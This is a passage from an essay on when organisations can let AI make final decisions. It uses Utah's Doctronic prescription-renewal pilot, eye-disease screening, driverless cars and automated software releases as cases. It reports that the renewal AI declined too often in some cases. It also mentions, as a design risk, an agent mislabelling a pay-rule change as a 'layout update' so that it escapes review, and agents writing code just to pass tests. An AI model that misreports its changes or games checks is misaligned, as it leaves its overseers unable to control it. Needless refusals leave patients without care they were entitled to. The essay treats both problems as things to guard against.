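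Results can also change while the software stays the same. Wong and colleagues examined the Epic Sepsis Model again in 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the increase was probably warranted because the remaining patients were sicker, but staff had to handle far more alerts per patient at an already difficult time.

Evidence of stability takes time to collect, and models are soon replaced. Epoch's October round tested Claude Fable 5.1, and by November Fable 5.2 had replaced it. A hospital that spent a year studying one version would have results for software that was no longer sold. It could keep the old version for as long as the developer supported it, or rerun a fixed set of local cases before accepting each update. Rerunning cases is more practical, but it will detect only the kinds of failure those cases cover.

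### Fifty thousand errors from one model

Even a system that met all five requirements would make mistakes, and its mistakes would differ in kind from those of many separate doctors. If one model handled 10 million cases a year and erred in 0.5% of them, it would make 50,000 errors. Doctors who erred in 1% of the same cases would make 100,000. Using the model would therefore result in 50,000 fewer errors, which is a strong argument for using it.

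The average can hide a group of patients for whom the model does much worse. Suppose 40,000 of the model's errors come from a single fault that affects one group, which makes up 200,000 of the 10 million patients. The model is then wrong in 20% of this group's cases and in about 0.1% of everyone else's. If doctors err in 1% of cases in every group, they would make only 2,000 errors among these 200,000 patients. Replacing the doctors with the model would therefore halve the total number of errors but make errors twenty times as common in this group.

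Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors each err independently in 1% of cases, both are wrong in 0.01%, or 1,000 of the 10 million. The true number is higher because doctors tend to find the same cases hard. But a patient who takes a scan to another hospital that runs the same model may get the same wrong answer, and both opinions could be wrong in close to 50,000 cases. A model from a different company would help less than it seems, because different models often choose the same wrong answer.

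Speed adds to the danger. At ten million cases a year, the model handles about 27,400 a day. If an update raised its error rate from 0.5% to 5% and nobody noticed for ten days, it would make about 12,300 extra errors in hospitals across the country, more than any individual doctor could make in that time.

A single fault in a model is easier to find and correct than thousands of unrelated ones. Once somebody notices the 40,000 errors, the developer can repair the model everywhere, but nobody can retrain every tired or poorly taught doctor at once. Whether shared errors count for or against AI therefore depends on how quickly somebody detects them. That is a reason to report results separately for each kind of patient, and for neighbouring hospitals to use different models.

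### Is a profession more than its tasks?

Some people think AI is already good enough to make many decisions alone. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven. The case for letting such a system decide does not require it to be good at everything. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that professional work breaks down into tasks, many of which machines can do, and that people want the result more than they want a professional. For example, a patient who can get a reliable scan reading tonight has little reason to wait two weeks for a radiologist's.

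This side also has decades of evidence that experts overrate their own judgment. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that simple formulas often predict as well as clinicians or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

Meehl also gave the best example in favor of human judgment. A formula may predict that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction. The old union agreement is a fact of this kind. Defenders of the professions hold that much of a practitioner's value lies in noticing such facts. Donald Schön added in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that professionals rarely receive a well-formed problem and first have to work out what the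 problem is. Tests of AI nearly always skip that step because the person who writes the test has already done it.

Measured tasks are also a small part of some jobs. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa and colleagues, 2013) found that radiologists in Vancouver spent about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent much of the rest talking to colleagues, supervising, teaching and carrying out procedures. A tool that read every scan perfectly would leave most of that other work unchanged. But a hospital could still let the tool make the decisions involved in interpreting images, so this is a better argument against replacing radiologists than against letting software issue reports.

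Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and that more of their departures are wrong than right. An organisation can test whether this is true of its own practitioners by recording every occasion on which one used a fact the system lacked, and counting how often this improved the result. If it almost never did, the argument for relying on professional judgment would be hard to defend for that task. If it often did, the record would support that argument and also show the organisation which facts to give the system.

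### One task or the whole job

Making a single decision well does not require general competence. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, even though the same model failed every remaining task. According to METR, on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that identified the tasks on which the model consistently succeeded could rely on it for those, regardless of its average success rate.

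Competence at one task is enough only if a person or another system checks that the task is the right one. A laboratory can let software release normal blood results because the sample, the measurement and the normal range are fixed before the software acts. A tool that reads chest scans for nodules needs a person or another system to check that the scan belongs to the right patient and that the doctor was worried about nodules. The four remaining requirements still apply to a narrow system, but they are much easier to test when the system can take only two or three actions.

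Joining narrow systems does not produce a generally competent one. Suppose a hospital divides a patient's care into 20 steps and has software that gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects them, all 20 steps will be right for only about 82% of patients. A good doctor also makes errors at individual steps, but often catches them because a later result does not fit. Testing the software on each step would not measure this ability to notice that something is wrong overall, so the hospital would have to test for it separately.

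OpenAI divides its own research similarly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. General competence becomes necessary when an organisation wants to hand over those choices too, or when nobody remains to make them, as in a clinic that has lost its doctors.

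## How final decisions are handed to AI one task at a time

Nobody has shown that an AI system meets all five requirements for general competence, but organisations already let software make some final decisions, one task at a time. Utah's experiment with prescription renewals shows in detail how this works, because the state has published its contract, its letters and some of the results.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

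Since January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic has let Utah residents pay $4 to have its AI system renew a blood-pressure prescription that has run out. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in their health. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks, one of the company's doctors takes over.

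The law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so Doctronic needed an exemption. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, suspends enforcement of certain state rules for 12 months. The AI may renew prescriptions for only about 190 listed drugs, for conditions such as asthma, diabetes and depression. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

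Doctors check less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Renewals | What a doctor reviews | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance review | first 250 in each drug group | every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | the doctor |
| Later review | next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards | the AI, unless its rules call for a doctor |
| Sampling | all others | 5–10% each month | the AI, unless its rules call for a doctor |

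The original contract counted the first 250 patients across all drugs. The state later required 250 filled prescriptions in each drug group, and its own approval, before that group could leave advance review. This is a clear improvement, because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of how well the AI will handle antidepressants.

Once people review the system's decisions only after they take effect, the system is autonomous in the sense used here. A doctor who reads the case a few days later can still stop the drug, but the patient may already have taken several doses.

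### What 97% agreement means

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97% is the share of these recommendations that at least one of the two doctors approved.

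The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the renewal could still count towards the 97%.

The AI declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and the doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a wait. But a retuned system might make different errors, so the earlier results would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

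In October, the Utah public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published later figures. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises them, reporting that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The 72% probably leaves out requests that ended early, for instance because the drug was not on the list.

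Doctors also flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. That is about 0.6% of all requests, or more than 2% of the number the AI completed. These disagreements do not necessarily mean that patients were harmed. Three months into the pilot, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic, in its own analyses, had rated the disputed cases no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

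Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures for the state. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement because doctors also differ over renewals, but two doctors with the same incomplete information can agree on a wrong decision.

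### How much 250 clean cases prove

Suppose a drug group completes its 250 advance reviews with no errors. A system with an error rate of 1 in 200 would still have a 29% chance of achieving this, so a clean record does not show that the error rate is close to zero.

The rule of three gives the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

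(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if the AI made no errors in either stage of full review, its true error rate could therefore still be roughly 1 in 400 renewals. That might be acceptable for vitamin D, which is on the list, but not for a blood thinner, where a mistake can kill. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error. At the pace of the pilot's first nine months, Utah would need more than 37 years to collect them.

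The rule applies only if there have been no errors. With one error the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with three to about 7.8/n. If the 13 disputed renewals count as errors, Utah's limit must be calculated differently.

It also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 60% of them, the limit after 250 apparently clean cases is 3/(0.6 × 250), or 2%.

The state also weakened its threshold by counting prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. One patient's renewals are not independent, because a fact missing from one may be missing from all of them. The state did strengthen the threshold by separating the drug groups.

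A group of drugs can also have a clean record even though one drug in it is dangerous. If a drug accounts for 2% of a group's renewals, doctors will have reviewed only five cases of it. The approximation 3/n is poor for so few cases, but the exact upper limit on the drug's error rate is 45%. Even a long record doesn't cover patients unlike those already treated or a new version of the software.

The stages are still worth having because they are very likely to expose a system that errs often. A system that erred in 5% of cases would have almost no chance of handling 250 cases without a mistake. Sampling is a much weaker check. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors read 50, they would have only about a 40% chance of seeing a fault that affected 1% of renewals.

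### Missing records and the medical board

More cases would not fill the gaps in the AI's information. The pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing or whether a hospital doctor decided last week to stop the drug.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record for prescription renewals. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and to note why any patient refuses both. The office reasoned that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions on limited information. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and requiring the record might shut out the people the service could help most.

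That is a reasonable argument about access. But the office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the service treats. It was reassured by the drug list, which it described as excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. It quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who write in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

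The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. For a blood thinner, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding before renewing the prescription, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because without one a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. As of July, none of the five specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

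The state refused a day later. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board's role was advisory. That argument is persuasive while a doctor reviews each renewal before it is sent, but it no longer applies once the AI sends renewals by itself. The AI office has since formed a working group with the board and now consults it on new proposals.

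### Who answers for a wrong renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, according to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Companies in the programme must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and injured patients keep their usual right to sue.

The contract provides less for accountability than for liability. The licensing division promises not to take action against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to rely on the AI and be the named prescriber. After advance review ends, the named prescriber could be someone who never saw the case and whose licence is not at risk over it. The AI office maintains that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. Not punishing doctors for decisions they did not make is reasonable, but then somebody else needs to have a duty to explain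 those decisions to patients.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a court had enforced that cap, a patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal would have gained little from the company's insurance. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now forbids companies in the programme to disclaim liability broadly for medical harm. But an August article by Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, so an injured patient would need to know which version applied.

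Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in advance review. Based on figures through September, at most two drug groups could have reached 250 completed renewals. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to continue the pilot. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Another company in the programme, Nolla Health, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and gels. This requires a new medical judgment, whereas a prescription renewal repeats one a doctor has already made.

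### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Autonomous AI has a longer record in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, without a doctor having to read the photographs first.

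In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. It therefore missed roughly one case in eight, far more than the 1 in 10,000 that might be a sensible target for a dangerous drug.

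That miss rate was acceptable largely because the disease usually progresses slowly, so another test a year later can often still catch it in time. A false alarm leads only to an examination by a specialist. Many people with diabetes also miss their recommended eye examinations. In a later randomised trial with 164 young patients (Wolf et al., 2024), all of those offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way.

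The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's performance and took out malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for photographing the right patient, using the system as instructed and following up on a referral. This division matches what each party controls. It is easier to draw than in Utah because nearly everything the system needs is in the photographs. When a renewal goes wrong in Utah, the company could blame the patient's answers, the pharmacy database or a record it never received.

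### When a company stands in for the driver

A driverless taxi has no driver to prosecute or sue, so lawmakers are making companies responsible instead. California requires a company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests or operates such cars. Since July 2026, the state's police have also been able to send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule. Once the main provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 take effect, an authorised company will have to answer for how each self-driving car drives. A person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself.

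California also approves driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and needs a further permit before offering them to the public. Regulators can reverse these steps. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators.

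The rule of three explains why proving such cars safe takes so long. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers, whose rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Regulators can learn sooner from injuries and minor collisions, which are much more common. Crashes are also easier to count than bad prescription renewals, because a patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate may never connect the damage to a drug.

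### Code that nobody reviews before release

Software companies let machines make many final decisions long before they had coding agents. *Automating safe, hands-off deployments* (2020), by Clare Liguori of Amazon, explains that an engineer at the company reviews each code change before it is merged, but nobody has to approve its release. An automated pipeline installs the change on a small part of the service, waits, and then extends it in waves. A typical pipeline waits at least an hour after the first small installation and 12 hours after the first region. If errors rise, the pipeline restores the old version.

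Google has also reduced review before merging. *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020) describes changes that make the same simple edit in thousands of places. An experienced engineer still makes a decision about the expected pattern, but uses software to approve every edit that fits it and reads only the exceptions.

Renovate, a tool that updates the outside code a project relies on, can merge its own changes. Automatic merging is off by default, and when it is on, Renovate normally waits for the project's tests to pass. Its documentation lists updates to code-style checkers as a suitable use. A faulty checker will usually fail visibly in the tests, and customers never run it.

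StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, has gone much further. In February 2026 it described an AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Agents test their work against simulated copies of services such as Slack and against scenarios kept apart from the code, so that they cannot write code just to pass them. People on the team decide what the software should do and whether the scenarios describe it well. This is bold for a security product, because a flaw could let an intruder into a customer's systems, and restoring the old version of the software would not undo any theft.

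The payroll company in the second invented case could combine these practices by sorting its changes according to risk and how easily it could reverse them.

| Change | Likely harm if wrong | Can the company reverse it? | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a code-style checker | a failed test | yes, within minutes | the agent, once tests pass |
| New layout for a report | customers cannot find a figure | yes, by restoring the old layout | the agent, with staged release and a weekly audit |
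| New overtime rule | wrong pay | only partly, by sending corrections | an engineer who has checked the customers' contracts |
| Deletion of old pay records | permanent loss | not without a backup | two people |

The software that enforces these categories must not let the agent choose the category for its own changes, because an agent that labelled the overtime change a "layout update" would escape review. The company could instead base the category on which files a change touches, though a harmless-looking file can sometimes affect pay.

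### Conditions for handing over a decision

Doctronic, eye screening, driverless cars and automated releases have similar safeguards, and any organisation could require them before handing a decision to AI.

The task has to be narrow enough that people can list the information the system needs and the actions it may take. Utah's AI office demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do greater harm or be harder to undo. A careful software company sorts its changes in a similar way. By that standard, the list of drugs the AI may renew is too broad if it includes drugs whose safety depends on tests the AI cannot see.

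Human review should shrink in stages, and the number of error-free cases required at each stage should depend on how much harm an error could do. Utah requires 250 for every drug group, which is simple to administer but sets the same requirement for blood thinners as for lower-risk drugs like antihistamines. A system should also return to an earlier stage after a major update.

Someone with money or insurance must accept liability before the system starts work, and the terms of use must not remove that protection. Someone must also have the duty and the knowledge to explain an error, and a name on a prescription does not guarantee either.

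Incident reports need a source other than the company's own customers. Doctronic must report to the state any harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell a service that charged $4. The state could learn more by comparing the renewals with hospital admissions, if patients agreed. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and a crash tends to leave witnesses and a police record.

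Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw permission quickly. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, and Amazon's software can restore an old version without human approval. But withdrawing permission is practical only if the work can be done another way. Utah could stop Doctronic with little disruption because clinics and pharmacies still handle nearly all prescription renewals. If an AI system handled most renewals for ten years and clinics dismissed the staff who had done this work, suspending the system could leave thousands of patients without their medicine. A regulator would then hesitate to act even on good evidence of harm, unless it had required a second supplier or enough trained people to take over.
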